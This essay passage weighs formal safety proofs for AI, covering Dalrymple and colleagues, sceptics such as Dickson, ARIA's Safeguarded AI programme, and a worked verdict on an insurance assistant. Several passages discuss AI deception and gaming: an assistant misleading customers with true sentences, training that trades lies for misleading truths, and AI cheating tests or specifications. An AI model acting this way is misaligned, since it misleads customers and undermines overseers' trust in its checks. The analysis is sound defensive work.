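### The case for guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three parts: a model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a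 decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning such AI unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, as with medicines.

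Advocates of safety proofs know that specifications are difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the main reasons to worry about AI, and they call "harm" a vague predicate with controversial edge cases. They rank specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want). Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3.

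They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. This helps when the right definition is on the list, but a definition that nobody has written down gets no weight. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to score ever higher on it. This defends well against a system that optimises the specification itself, but it doesn't stop the insurance developer from choosing the best-selling of a thousand assistants that all fully satisfy D.

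### The sceptics and the replies

Dickson (2024) made the best-known case against such hopes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has a precise enough model of the physical world for a proof to guarantee what will happen in it. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software.

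He also doubts that anyone can easily define misinformation, because a real photograph shown out of context can mislead people. The flood answer is the same kind of case.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, argues that a world model and a specification don't solve the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather ask directly what people are worried about and why it would or wouldn't happen, but he still includes formal verification as one method among several.

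Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also allow for error in the model. If it has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof about 100 steps still gives at least 0.999^100, or about 90%, confidence. This reply works better for errors in the model than for errors in the definition. People can notice a wrong prediction when events differ from it, but they may not notice a problem with the flood answer, since the model can predict exactly what the customer will believe.

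In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that developers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. He wants to start with infrastructure, for instance by proving that hardware never leaks a secret key. Another commenter thought Dickson had attacked a straw man. It may be impossible to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, but advocates have proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make listed pathogens.

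A third commenter explained that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program. But she can't even state precisely that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. "The answer opens with a plain statement about flood cover" is like the motor property, while "the assistant misleads nobody" is like the database one. The two sides disagree much less about narrow properties like the motor one than their titles suggest.

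Some sceptics offer theorems of their own. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are computationally intractable. Omohundro's reply applies here too, since a problem that is intractable in general can still be easy for systems designed to be verified.

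*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and proves that safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible under its definitions. This result depends on its definitions as much as a safety proof does, but an overly strict definition of safety is a serious weakness in an impossibility proof, because people may be content with a system that makes one false claim in a million answers.

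### Where ARIA has taken the idea

The largest test of this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to show that AI could work in important industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

That plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that he no longer saw much value in paying a team to train specialised ones. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million set aside for that training to tools for modelling and verification. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The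 first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA gives urgency and the pace of AI as its reasons, and doesn't mention difficulty defining harm. Still, the programme has moved towards properties that are easier to define. It builds on an American project in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

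Dalrymple said in 2025 that a proof checker's feedback is much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true of the proof, but the definition is still easier to cheat. Ammann recognises this, writing that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". In her thesis, she calls for tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and for ways to let the public deliberate over acceptable risks. ARIA's funding call, which closed on 1 July 2026, had a separate track for adversarial evaluation.

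Ammann's point is also the best answer to Hatfield-Dodds. Moving a problem is useful if the move makes the problem easier to inspect, and a reviewer can read a page of definitions but not billions of model weights. She has to read that page carefully, because more now depends on it.

### A proof inside a safety case

A third group would use a proof as one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written safety cases. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for one and allow it to combine theoretical and empirical arguments. People are still working out what a safety case should contain for the most capable AI models, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sets out to rethink the foundations of safety cases.

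The insurance reviewer's three-step argument would form one branch of the case, with its adequacy premise stated as a claim that needs support. Other branches could cover the volunteer trial, the clerk and the company's promise to pay customers whom the assistant misled. Bloomfield and Rushby ask people who write safety cases to record "defeaters", which are reasons a step might be wrong. A false pass is a defeater for the adequacy premise, so the flood answer would be recorded in the document instead of a private email.

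A machine-checked theorem can make the whole document that contains it look stronger than it is. Developers also tend to collect evidence in their own favour. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds of criticism.

This third position seems the strongest for a disputed word such as "deception". A proof with a doubtful definition is still some evidence, and this position counts it without making the whole decision depend on it. If the 9/10 theorem is valid and fits the running system, the assistant never asserts a sentence it considers improbable. Suppose that before seeing the proof, the reviewer put the risk of plain lies at 6% and the risk of misleading truths at 4%. The proof removes the 6%. She must then ask whether the developer trained the assistant to meet the definition, because that training may have replaced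 lies with misleading truths and raised the 4% towards 10%.

Even Dickson's figures for Mars suggest that a limited proof has value. If half of missions fail and software causes a fifth of those failures, perfect software would cut the failure rate to about 40%, which is worth a great deal on an expensive mission.

The proof also helps testers decide where to look. Any misleading answer that remains must consist of sentences the assistant rates at 0.9 or above, so the assistant is either confidently wrong or using true statements to mislead. Testers can concentrate on questions where a true sentence could leave a false impression, such as questions about exclusions. The developer also had to write down what counts as an assertion and where the system ends, so the reviewer has specific choices to challenge.

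### Writing the verdict

The reviewer can put her conclusion on one page under six headings.

1. Frame. List everything that runs when a customer asks a question, and say which parts the proof covers. Include the variables, propositions, goals and reference policies that somebody chose. For a proof of non-agency, say whether the boundary includes the training loop.
2. Definition. State in plain words what the theorem rules out, without using "deceptive" or "agent". Say who wrote the definition and whether the prover could change it.
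3. Known false passes. Describe each one and say whether it could occur in this use. If there are none, say who searched, for how long, and how many planted gaps they found.
4. Selection history. Give the number of systems and definitions the developer tried, and what he rewarded. If he kept no record, assume that he selected for whatever earns him money.
5. Residual risk. Give a range for the chance that the definition is inadequate and another for the risk if it is, then multiply them. Count a second proof or safeguard as independent only if there is a reason to think it doesn't share the first one's blind spots.
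6. Decision. Compare the residual risk with a limit that the company set in advance. Name the uses that the proof supports and the ones it doesn't, and say what new evidence would reopen the question.

For the assistant with the 9/10 threshold, the page might read as follows.

The proof covers the assistant alone, without the program that shortens its answers. It shows that the assistant never asserts a sentence it gives a probability below 0.9. It does not rule out true sentences that mislead, and we know of one, about burst pipes, that would mislead customers who ask about floods. The developer chose this assistant from 1,000 because it sold the most renewals. Since the definition allows a sentence we know to be misleading, we put the risk that the assistant misleads customers about their cover at between 5% and 50%, above the company's limit of 0.5%. The proof supports using the assistant,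 without the shortening program, to tell customers when their payments are due, but not to answer questions about cover. We will reconsider if the developer proves that every answer about an excluded event begins by saying that the event is excluded, and a trial shows that customers understand this.
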